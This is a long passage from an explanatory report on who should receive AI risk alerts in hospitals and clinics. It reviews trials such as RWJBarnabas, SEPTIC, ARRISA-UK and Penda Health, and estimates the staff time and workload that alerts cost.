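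RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share of these patients' hospital stays with a response team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for patients' risk.

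The study was not randomised, and the extra activations are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Activations rose by 12.2 percentage points and mortality fell by 4.5 points. If the extra activations alone were responsible, more than one in three would have saved a life. That seems too high, unless the teams also helped many patients through phone calls or visits that didn't count as activations. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

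Other changes may have contributed. AONL reports that RWJBarnabas also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths, and the health system was still completing its move to Epic's record software in 2024.

Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier, less encouraging randomised trial of this route, in which Kollef and colleagues sent automated deterioration alerts to a response team. Patients with alerts had shorter hospital stays but were no less likely to die or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and dates from 2014, so it can't rule out a benefit from current models and better-organised teams.

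Direct paging also makes the team responsible for sorting out false alarms. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration With the Rapid Response* (Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2025), a study plan from the Ottawa Hospital, describes a way to limit this work for patients who wear portable monitors. When the software signals danger, the team's nurse phones or visits the ward. If the readings look wrong, the team's nurse and the bedside nurse check the equipment. A team member sees the patient only if they suspect real deterioration, and starts a formal response if necessary. The phone call lets the team use the bedside nurse's knowledge without making that nurse responsible for the alert.

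A response team that receives the alert may still have little influence over the patient's treatment. At Inha University Hospital, for example, ward staff could decline the response team's advice. A team that can write its own orders avoids this problem but may start treatment that conflicts with the ward's plan.

### When nobody answers

Whoever receives the alert first, the hospital needs a rule for what happens if they don't answer. The simplest rule is to repeat the alert, but repeats go to the person who is already too busy to answer. A better rule is to pass the alert to someone else after a set time, as the rule-based alert in the Michigan children's unit did, but without also sending repeats.

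Some hospitals involve a second person from the start. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Florida where the sepsis alert normally pages a nursing team leader, who decides whether to call the response team. Under the plan for the SCREEN trial, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a rule-based alert goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician must acknowledge it. Requiring two acknowledgements makes an alert harder to overlook, but it also doubles the clicking for every false alarm.

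The pause after an alert can hide a failure to act. COMPOSER stops sending alerts for 12 hours once a nurse clicks that she will notify a physician. If another patient then collapses and she forgets, no new alert will remind her, often for the rest of her shift. The six-hour pause that DIHI describes at Duke starts even if nobody reads the page. It would be safer to use a short pause until someone has recorded an assessment of the patient, and a long one only after that.

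Shift changes cause a similar problem. If a nurse accepts an alert at 6:50 and goes home at 7:00, the next nurse will see no alert because of the pause. Sending alerts to a role, such as the response nurse on duty, works better than sending them to a named person, as long as the phone is handed to whoever takes over the role. An unresolved alert should also appear on the handover list, with a note of who has seen the patient and what remains to be done.

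The table lists where each route is likely to fail and a possible remedy. The remedies follow from how the routes work, but no trial has compared them in this setting.

| Route | If nobody answers | At shift change |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Pass the alert to the charge nurse | Show open alerts to the incoming nurse, even during a pause |
| Treating physician | Pass it to the senior doctor on call | Update the list of who covers each patient before the doctor leaves |
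| Nurse and physician together | Let either one call the response team if the other is busy | Repeat the conversation if both have changed |
| Remote nurse | The remote nurse phones the hospital again or calls a supervisor | Hand over all open cases as a list |
| Rapid response team | Pass the page to a second team member, then to intensive care | Keep one phone for the role and confirm who holds it |

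The remote nurse has an advantage because following up on unanswered alerts is part of her job. On the other routes, the software records that an alert has gone unanswered, but nobody knows unless the hospital assigns someone to check.

### Why the results cannot rank the routes

All four of the main programmes reported benefits, but they measured different things in different patients.

| Programme | Recipient | Patients compared | Main result |
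|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Patients with sepsis, before and after | In-hospital mortality 9.5%, against a predicted 11.4% |
| Stanford | Nurse and physician | Medical patients just above and below the threshold | Escalations 10.4 percentage points lower |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Flagged patients, with and without the programme | 30-day mortality 15.8% against 20.4% |
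| RWJBarnabas | Response team | High-risk patients, before and after | In-hospital mortality 18.6% against 23.1% |

Mortality fell by 4.5 percentage points at RWJBarnabas and by an estimated 1.9 in San Diego, but this difference does not show that paging the response team works better than alerting nurses. The RWJBarnabas patients had more than twice the risk of death to begin with, so the same proportional benefit would save more of them. The relative estimates are close: a 17% lower risk in San Diego, a 16% lower risk at Kaiser and 18% lower odds at RWJBarnabas. However, odds and risks are different measures, and this similarity may be a coincidence.

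Stanford and RWJBarnabas used the same model, but Stanford counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome that the huddle should prevent, while RWJBarnabas wanted more calls because the team's visit was the treatment. If Stanford had paged the response team directly, its main outcome would have looked worse even if more patients had survived.

Each hospital also changed several things at once. During about six months of preparation, San Diego surveyed and trained nurses, had physicians review the alerts before they went live, and adjusted the algorithm. Kaiser's programme included response nurses with no other patients and standard procedures for palliative care. A hospital that copied only the alert route would miss these other changes, any of which might have produced the benefit.

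The San Diego results show that who receives the alert does not fully explain whether mortality falls. Both emergency departments used the same model and sent the alert to nurses, but mortality fell significantly only at the "safety net" hospital, which serves many patients with few other options for care, and not at the highly specialised one. The difference could come from the patients, the staffing or chance.

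Some studies are even less useful for this question because they group different recipients together. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. In the alert group, warnings went either to the patients' nurses and physicians or to a response team of intensive care physicians. The study was not randomised, and it compared alerts with no alerts, so it cannot show which recipients accounted for the difference between the groups.

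### The SEPTIC trial

To compare recipients fairly, a hospital must change only who receives the alert and keep the model, threshold, staff and training the same. The SEPTIC trial at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital did this for nurses and prescribers, the clinicians who can order treatment. Its rule-based alerts use the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which set limits for temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cells.

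In Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, researchers randomly assigned each patient who met the criteria to one of four groups: no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescriber, or alerts to both. The alert popped up when the relevant clinician opened the patient's chart. The main question was whether the alerts shortened the time to sepsis treatment.

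With this factorial design, the researchers can answer several questions using the same patients. To find the effect of alerting nurses, they can compare the two groups with a nurse alert to the two without one, and they can do the same for prescribers. They can also use the group with both alerts to see whether a second alert helps once one person has been told, or is only another interruption.

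The exclusion rules reflect the different jobs of prescribers and nurses. The prescriber's alert leaves out patients who already have orders for sepsis treatment, so it can prompt a missing order. The nurse's alert leaves out patients whose samples staff have already collected or whose treatment they have completed, so it can also reveal an order that nobody has carried out.

The emergency department trial enrolled 25,668 patients. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients (SEPTIC-IP)* describes a parallel trial with the same four groups and 12,284 patients on the wards. The best recipient may differ between the two settings, because a physician is usually nearby in an emergency department, while a ward nurse may be alone with the patient for hours.

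The emergency trial began in November 2023, and Columbia University lists it as complete in July 2024. Its results do not appear to be public yet, and Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists only its protocol as a related publication.

When the results appear, they will be the best evidence on whether to alert nurses, prescribers or both, but they may not fully apply to AI alerts. Many patients without sepsis meet the SIRS criteria, so staff may dismiss these pop-ups more readily than warnings from a more accurate model. The same nurses and physicians treat patients in all four groups so, as in the Vanderbilt trial, they might come to read the absence of a pop-up as reassurance, or become more alert to sepsis in everyone. The trial has no group in which a remote nurse or a response team receives the alert, so it won't show whether to alert them instead of ordinary ward staff.

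### What dedicated screening staff cost

The Kaiser programme spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals may not be able to afford the same approach.

Keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time nurses at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Kaiser's model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 210 ward patients would have six a day. If each alert took 15 minutes to screen, the nurses would spend a total of an hour and a half on screening every 24 hours.

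Twenty hospitals of the same size would produce 120 alerts a day, or 30 hours of screening. Two nurses on duty around the clock could cover this, which would require 8.4 full-time nurses, or 0.42 per hospital. Sharing the service would cut the staffing cost by about nine-tenths. Follow-up calls and busy hours would add to the workload, but the single hospital would still pay its nurse mostly to wait. It could give her other work, but she might then be busy when an alert arrives.

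Dedicated screening looks better as a hospital adds more models. If the single hospital ran five models that each produced six alerts a day, the nurse would spend seven and a half hours screening instead of an hour and a half, at no extra staffing cost. Sending those 30 alerts to bedside nurses and physicians would mean more interruptions for people who are already busy. A central nurse could also notice that two models had flagged the same patient and make one call.

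Software can remove some duplicate alerts without a nurse, but it may also remove alerts that staff need. RWJBarnabas holds back a deterioration message if the patient had a sepsis alert in the past six hours. This works if someone acted on the sepsis alert, but if nobody did, the rule blocks a message that could have led staff to rescue the patient.

One screening nurse cannot judge every condition equally well. A nurse with critical-care training may be good at assessing a patient whose breathing is getting worse but poorly placed to decide whether a drug combination is dangerous, so PARADE sends its list to pharmacists. Some alerts don't need a physician or a response team. The 2026 review that describes the Stanford study also covers a fall-risk tool that sends daily alerts with recommended nursing care. Ward nurses can act on most such advice themselves, so a remote screener would add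 delay and expense.

Language models could make chart review cheaper. COMPOSER-LLM already does part of a screening nurse's work by reading clinical notes. But a hospital would still have to pay for a response nurse to examine patients wherever ward staff cannot respond in time.

A shared screening service is a reasonable choice for a hospital that belongs to a large group and runs several models. A single hospital could start by sending general deterioration alerts to its existing response team, with the threshold set high enough that the team can check every patient flagged. Sepsis alerts in the emergency department could go to nurses, if each nurse receives only a few a month and can reach a physician quickly. If the hospital has no response team at night, it needs to name someone else to go to the bedside before it switches the alerts on.

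## Who should act on a risk alert in a clinic or general practice?

Outside hospital, a nurse, pharmacist or care manager (someone who coordinates a patient's care between visits) is often better placed than a physician to act on a risk alert. The patient is usually at home when the risk estimate changes, and a short visit leaves the physician little time to address a danger that may be months away. A clinic also has no response team to call if everyone is busy.

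| Route | When someone sees the alert | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert during a visit | When the patient comes in for any reason | The clinician can question and examine the patient at once | Misses patients who don't come in, and competes with the reason for the visit |
| Inbox message to the physician | Between visits | Reaches someone who can change the treatment | Joins a long queue, and someone still has to contact the patient |
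| Worklist for a nurse, pharmacist or care manager | At a set time each week | Covers patients who haven't been in touch | Needs paid time, and often a physician's signature |
| Message to the patient | Straight away | Takes little staff time | Can frighten people, and may not reach those who most need help |

The best way to deliver an alert depends on the action needed. An alert during the visit suits a decision the clinician is about to make, although the Vanderbilt trial suggests that it may have to interrupt the clinician to have any effect. A worklist suits a task that takes several phone calls.

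### One child, two routes

Suppose software estimates a nine-year-old boy's chance of an asthma attack in the coming year. In early September the estimate passes the alert threshold, because he has needed steroid tablets twice since the spring and his parents have not collected his preventer inhaler since June. He feels well and has no appointment.

If his practice uses a flag that appears when staff open his record, no one sees it until 9 October, when his mother brings him in with an earache. In a ten-minute appointment, the doctor treats the ear, notices the flag and asks about his inhalers. His mother says she stopped the preventer over the summer because he seemed fine. The doctor renews the prescription and asks reception to book an asthma review. If he hadn't had an earache, the first person to see the flag might have been a doctor treating him after an asthma attack.

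If the practice uses a worklist, an asthma nurse finds him third on a list of eight the following Monday. Nobody answers the phone that day, but on Thursday she reaches his mother, who tells her the same thing about the preventer. The nurse can't prescribe, so she sends the doctor one specific request. She books a visit to check how he uses the inhaler and write a plan for what the family should do if his breathing gets worse. Two weeks later she checks whether they have collected the prescription.

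In this case, the worklist gets the boy help about a month sooner, and it also works for a child who never gets an earache. But it takes several calls and an extra visit, and it can fail without anyone noticing. If the phone number is out of date, the nurse may give up after two attempts and leave the boy's name on the list. A practice that also keeps the flag has another chance to help him when he next comes in.

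### What clinicians asked for

Clinicians disagree about where a risk alert should go. In *Clinical Needs Assessment of a Machine Learning–Based Asthma Management Tool*, Zheng, Ohde and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 clinicians at Mayo Clinic sites in Minnesota about A-GPS, a tool that estimates a child's risk of an asthma attack within a year and summarises the relevant parts of the record on one page. Some wanted an inbox message so that they could step in before the next attack. Others preferred a coloured marker in the chart or a reminder in the list of overdue care. One objected that an inbox message "just generates another inbox that the provider doesn't have time to handle", and thought it mattered more to have a nurse or care coordinator book a visit than to notify the physician.

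Clinicians also wanted the alert to suggest a next step. One described a bright red warning and asked, "how do you act on it?" This clinician wanted the warning to offer a few options that led straight to the orders.

The next step is harder to define for a patient with several illnesses. If an alert warns that an 80-year-old with heart failure, arthritis and depression may be admitted to hospital, clinicians still have to work out which problem to treat. For *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 health and social care professionals in Scotland and held focus groups with 28 patients and carers. One GP said that if a struggling practice gets predictions without any help in managing them, "then it just is another burden". Another wanted any list of high-risk patients to come with effective interventions that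 staff had been trained to deliver.

The professionals also doubted that existing tools were accurate enough for these patients. One GP had run the electronic frailty index, a rule-based score calculated from patients' records, on the practice's patients. It rated 51% as frail to some degree and 40 people as severely frail. When the GP checked those 40 with two other frailty measures, only about eight seemed to be severely frail. If a practice had offered all 40 a long home visit, about 32 of those visits would have gone to people who seemed less frail than the score indicated.

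Participants in both studies worried that risk alerts could frighten people. A clinician in the asthma study feared that parents who heard "high risk" might keep a child home from school or stop him playing outside. In Scotland, one patient thought the tools could cause new worry and mental health problems. Another said she would want to know her risk, but from someone she knew and trusted who left her some control over what happened next. An automated message to the patient is poorly suited to that.

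In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 clinicians who treat outpatients with advanced cancer. ALERT predicts whether a patient will die within six months and is meant to prompt an earlier conversation about what the patient wants from treatment. The clinicians thought an objective estimate could temper an oncologist's optimism and lead to earlier palliative care. They also thought it could help clinicians outside the cancer team. A nurse practitioner described a vascular surgeon who wanted to amputate a limb of a patient with little time left to live. An alert in the record might have prompted the surgeon to call the oncologist first.

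The clinicians worried that the model might become less accurate as new treatments arrive, and that it might take away patients' hope. One oncologist had seen patients come to accept their decline gradually and said, "I don't want to disturb the peace." The clinicians had not yet used the tool, but their concerns still suggest that a care manager should not be the one to deliver this prediction over the phone. She could book a longer appointment with the oncologist, who would deliver it instead.

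### Trials of risk flags

*Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical decision support for childhood asthma management* (Seol, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in which Mayo Clinic tested an earlier version of the asthma tool. In the trial, 42 primary-care clinicians looked after 184 children for a year. For half of the children, the clinician received a one-page report every three months with a summary of the record, the predicted risk and options for treatment. If the clinician chose to change the plan, an asthma care manager carried out the change.

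The reports led clinicians to arrange much more care for children in the report group than for the others, with 33 asthma visits against 4, 23 breathing tests against 12, and 18 referrals to an asthma management programme against 7. But 12% of the report group had an attack, compared with 15% of the others (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.96), and the trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

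The result is even harder to interpret because the groups were unequal from the start. In the year before the trial, 17% of the report group had had an attack, compared with 25% of the other children. The same clinicians also treated both groups and may have applied what they learned from the reports to all the children. Even a clear benefit would not have shown whether the prediction, the summary or the care manager caused it.

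*At-risk registers integrated into primary care to stop asthma crises* (Wilson, Musgrave and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger British trial, ARRISA-UK, which randomised 275 general practices. The trial used a conventional regression formula instead of machine learning to identify the 7% of asthma patients at highest risk. In half of the practices, a flag appeared whenever any staff member opened one of these patients' records. Representatives of each type of staff took online training and agreed how their colleagues should respond to it. For example, a receptionist might offer an early appointment, and a GP might check a patient's inhaler technique during a visit about something else.

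Over 12 months, 6.3% of at-risk patients in the flag practices had an asthma crisis (an emergency department visit, a hospital admission or death), compared with 7.2% in the other practices. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.82, but with a much narrower interval of 0.66 to 1.03, so the flags may have prevented some crises or none. The researchers lost data from about a third of the practices because of problems with linking records. Nearly a third of practices in both groups had reported flagging some at-risk patients before the trial, which would have made any effect harder to see.

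The care patients received provides little evidence of a benefit. Written asthma plans and inhaler checks did not clearly increase, and fewer patients in the flag practices were prescribed inhaled steroids, the standard preventer (81% against 86%). More of them received steroid tablets for an attack (30% against 26%), which could have kept some out of hospital. Neither difference was statistically significant.

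An inbox message can work when the next step is a single test. In the EAGLE trial at Mayo Clinic, an AI model checked electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians were emailed after a positive result with a suggestion to order an ultrasound scan of the heart. They got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not ordering it. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that clinicians who received the results found more patients with a weak heart, with a similar total number of scans.

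EAGLE's alert was for a condition the patient already had, which a scan could confirm. An asthma alert warns of an attack that may happen next winter, and preventing it depends on what the family does every day. According to the review, EAGLE was also not designed to show whether earlier diagnosis benefited patients.

### Checking every visit: Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, alerts the clinician while the patient is still there. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes. Its trials are among the best evidence on how primary-care clinicians respond to graded AI alerts, although it is not an early warning model because it doesn't predict future illness.

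Whenever the officer finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software reviews the record so far. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to run the check, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

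Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. OpenAI funded the study, and all but one of its authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool. The tool also ran for the other officers but didn't show them its warnings, so the researchers knew which warnings those officers would have received. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

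| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. But the physicians judged only what the officers had written, and the tool prompted officers to write more, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

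In the first month, officers often left serious warnings unresolved. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning still in place, about the same share as among officers who couldn't see the warnings. One infant with low oxygen died during this period. The software had produced several red warnings, but pop-ups were not yet appearing reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

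Penda then made the software faster and started coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. Each officer also saw how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool also began triggering fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from it.

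This is good evidence that installing an alert is not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from coaching, because the software improved at about the same time. The rate is also a risky target, because an officer can sometimes clear a red warning by adding a sentence to the notes, and ranking officers against their colleagues gives them a reason to do so.

The colours corresponded loosely to the quality of care. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended in green, so officers cannot rely on a green tick as approval.

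The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later, larger randomised trial of patient outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm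 from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which means no effect. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the rest. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

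Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when officers had the tool. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases, presumably because so many had followed sound advice only in part. Some officers may have had reasons that didn't appear in the notes, such as a medicine being out of stock.

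Officers can also follow bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a language-model tool at sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted at least part of the recommendation in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found no harm to patients.

The alert's advantage is that the clinician can still examine the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, an officer at Penda, heard a heart murmur in an infant. She credited AI Consult with helping her find it, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. But the tool could not help a child whose parents had not brought him to the clinic.

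### Outreach from a list, and who pays for it

The main argument for outreach by a team is that it can reach patients who haven't come in. Basu, Bermudez-Canete and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing AI solutions for population health in primary care* that AI should monitor all of a practice's patients, because relying on patients to get in touch favours those with time, transport and a shared language. For example, software could compare prescriptions with insurance claims to find a patient who has not collected a refill, and someone from the practice would then call to ask why.

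Their main evidence comes from a programme for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. An AI early warning system produced "chase lists" of patients for primary-care teams to contact. Enrolled patients had 22.9% fewer acute events than a matched comparison group, and 48.3% fewer hospital admissions of the kind that good outpatient care can prevent. These are large effects, but patients who answer the phone and agree to join a programme may already be better at looking after themselves, and matching on their records can't fully correct for that. Basu also co-wrote the Medicaid study, and the paper lists the company Waymark among its affiliations.

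Contacting patients automatically could reduce the clinic's work. Basu and colleagues cite a multilingual AI agent that engaged more Spanish-speaking patients in bowel cancer screening than conventional outreach did. An invitation to a routine test is easier to automate than a warning about one person's risk, which may raise questions that only a clinician can answer.

The strongest objection to outreach is that it creates unfunded work. A service manager told Arakelyan and colleagues that Scottish GPs, who are independent contractors, negotiate over new tasks. The manager said none of them thought proactive care was a bad idea, but they had to find the time and agree a price. Calling people who haven't asked for help also leaves less time for patients who have. A patient in the same study wanted the money spent on access to care, because "we can't get an appointment".

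In ARRISA-UK, the general practice does the work, but most of any savings go to the hospital budget. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the programme cost £163 per at-risk patient, including staff time for training and extra care. Other health service costs were £468 lower per patient, of which £418 came from fewer or cheaper hospital admissions. These savings may not be real, since the difference in crises could be due to chance.

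Some US contracts pay practices to keep patients out of hospital. Basu and colleagues report that savings from the Medicaid programme helped pay for the outreach team. A practice without such a contract would need separate funding for the staff before any savings appeared.

The amount of work depends on how many lists of at-risk patients a practice takes on. Practices in ARRISA-UK averaged about 40 at-risk asthma patients each. A nurse who spent 20 minutes on each patient four times a year would need 53 hours a year, or about an hour a week. Ten lists of that size would take more than ten hours a week, although one call could cover a patient who appeared on several lists.

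A practice should therefore decide how many patients its staff can contact each week and set the alert threshold to match. Otherwise, like Duke's case managers, its staff may get more names than they can help. It should also assign each list to someone who can do most of the work alone, such as a pharmacist for uncollected medicines or an asthma nurse for inhalers, with a named physician to approve changes in treatment. If nobody has time to work through a list, flagging patients during visits takes less staff time, but staff should expect it to miss patients who don't come in.

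## How much record-keeping time and mental effort do alerts cost?

A hospital or clinic needs to know how much staff time each alert takes so it can set an alert threshold its staff can handle. Someone has to read and answer the alert, return to the interrupted task, and do any follow-up work, such as examining the patient, phoning a doctor, taking blood and writing a note. The time spent answering is the easiest to measure, but the follow-up work probably takes far longer.

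### How researchers measure the cost

Every EHR keeps an audit log, a time-stamped record of what each user opens, types and clicks. According to *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care*, certification rules require this tracking for security and privacy. The logs let researchers study thousands of clinicians without disturbing them. To estimate time spent in the EHR, researchers add up the time between clicks, leaving out long gaps when the user has probably walked away.

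Measured record-keeping time depends on how long a gap in activity must be before a study excludes it. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* leaves out gaps of more than five minutes, while Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, set the limit at one minute. A doctor who reads a long note for three minutes without clicking adds three minutes to the first count and nothing to the second.

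Logs can also count how often a clinician switches between patients' charts, a rough measure of divided attention. But if an alert sends a nurse down the corridor for 15 minutes, the log shows a few seconds of clicking and then a gap.

Time-and-motion studies can capture that work, because an observer follows the clinician and times each task. In a 2019 study by Henreid and colleagues, an observer followed 20 emergency physicians for one shift each. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at the computer and 27% with patients. The observer waited outside patients' rooms, so the study counted all time inside as patient care. This method is expensive, and people may work differently when someone is watching. It also misses work done after the observer leaves. The researchers used audit logs to measure that work and found that the physicians spent another 1.3 hours on the EHR after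 their shifts.

Counting alerts is simpler, but similar totals can come from very different workloads. In the Michigan children's unit, Sears and colleagues counted about 900 sepsis alerts in each period, but these came from 406 patients in the first and 140 in the second. The average rose from about two alerts per patient to nearly seven. Counting also gives equal weight to an alert that a nurse closes in two seconds and one that leads to half an hour of work.

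Researchers often measure mental effort with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. In *Burnout and Cognitive Load Among Primary Care Clinicians*, clinicians rated their clinical work over the past month, so their answers can't show how much of the effort came from alerts.

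The questionnaire's results also depend on who answers it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that the average score among emergency clinicians fell from 72 to 32 after they received AI documentation software. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second. The two groups were mostly different people, and all 15 in the second used the software. Clinicians who disliked it may not have replied.

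No study seems to have measured staff time or mental workload before and after a hospital introduced an AI early warning system. The nearest evidence is the Penda trial in Kenya, where the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult, but that tool checks notes and does not predict illness.

### Reading and answering

Measurements of simpler alerts suggest that answering one takes about a minute. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* used EHR activity data to time two rule-based alerts about smoking in cancer clinics. Staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing the first alert and 52 seconds postponing it. For the second, completing took 50 seconds and postponing took 67. Postponing an alert therefore saved little or no time, and the alert would usually come back. The first alert fired 2.7 times for each time staff completed it.

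Two studies in a review by Fletcher, Burns and colleagues (2023), *Workload and workflow implications*, give similar figures for the time each alert takes. In one, primary-care clinicians received about 56 inbox-style alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them, or 52 seconds each. In the other, British general practices used a prompt for blood-borne virus testing, which clinicians estimated added 15 seconds to a consultation if they ignored it and two minutes if they accepted or declined it. About a fifth had needed to book another appointment because they ran out of time, and measuring the time spent on the prompt would not capture that appointment.

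### Getting back to the interrupted task

Resumption lag is the time it takes to restart a task after an interruption. In the laboratory experiment *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, it was about half a second, and slightly longer when the interruption came in the middle of a sequence of steps. But the experiment used short computer tasks, and a nurse halfway through preparing an infusion has much more to remember.

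Hospital studies have measured interruptions in general. In the Brazilian unit described in *Interruptions of activities experienced by nursing professionals in an intensive care unit*, observers recorded almost eight interruptions an hour, which took up 11% of nurses' working time. Six alerts in a 12-hour shift would add little to that rate.

Time lost may be the wrong measure of this burden, because an interruption can also make someone forget a task. *Time is of the essence* recorded 968 interruptions of doctors in training, about a fifth of them caused by pages. The doctors never went back to finish 36 of the interrupted tasks. They sometimes had a good reason, such as a cardiac arrest, but forgetting a blood test could matter more than losing a minute to a page.

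Nurses may also respond to an interruption while continuing their original task. In *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*, they did so in 78 of 81 interruptions to record-keeping. Multitasking was also the most common response to interruptions while giving medicines, the most frequently interrupted activity. Timing these interruptions would show little lost time, even if the distraction led to a mistake.

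### One shift, in minutes

Suppose six nurses care for 30 patients on a ward during a 12-hour shift. The system sends six alerts, and one is correct, which is plausible because deterioration is rare. For each alert, a nurse spends one minute answering it, one minute getting back to her previous task, ten minutes reassessing the patient and three minutes writing a note.

She phones a physician about the correct alert and two of the false ones, and each call takes both of them five minutes. The physician visits two of these patients, including the one who is deteriorating, for 15 minutes each. A nurse then takes blood samples from both patients and sends them off, which takes ten minutes for each.

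| Cost | Calculation | Staff minutes per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| Getting back to the interrupted task | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| Reassessment and note | 6 × 13 | 78 |
| Calls, counting both people | 3 × 10 | 30 |
| Physician visits | 2 × 15 | 30 |
| Blood samples | 2 × 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 170 |

The work the alerts trigger takes 158 of the 170 minutes (93%). The six nurses spend a total of 125 minutes, or about 21 minutes each, which is 3% of their shift. The physician spends 45 minutes, which could be harder to fit in if she is covering several wards.

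The times for this follow-up work are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured them for AI alerts. But even if each task took a quarter as long as assumed, the follow-up would still take about 40 minutes, compared with 12 for answering the alerts and returning to other work.

Answering alerts and recovering from the interruptions take up a larger share of the total time when alerts are numerous and require little follow-up. If the amount of follow-up work stayed the same, the ward would have to receive 79 pop-ups in a shift before answering and recovering from them took as long as that work. A family doctor with 56 inbox alerts a day is much closer to that situation than a ward nurse.

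Hospitals with few deterioration alerts therefore gain little from making each one quicker to answer. In the example, halving the answering time saves three minutes, while removing the five false alarms saves 120. Staff would have needed some of the remaining 50 minutes even without an alert, since they would probably have eventually noticed that the patient was deteriorating.

Alerts can also create follow-up work for people who never see them. At RWJBarnabas, for example, response-team activations rose, and an audit of the ward nurses' clicks would not count that extra work.

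### What clinicians feel and what the clock shows

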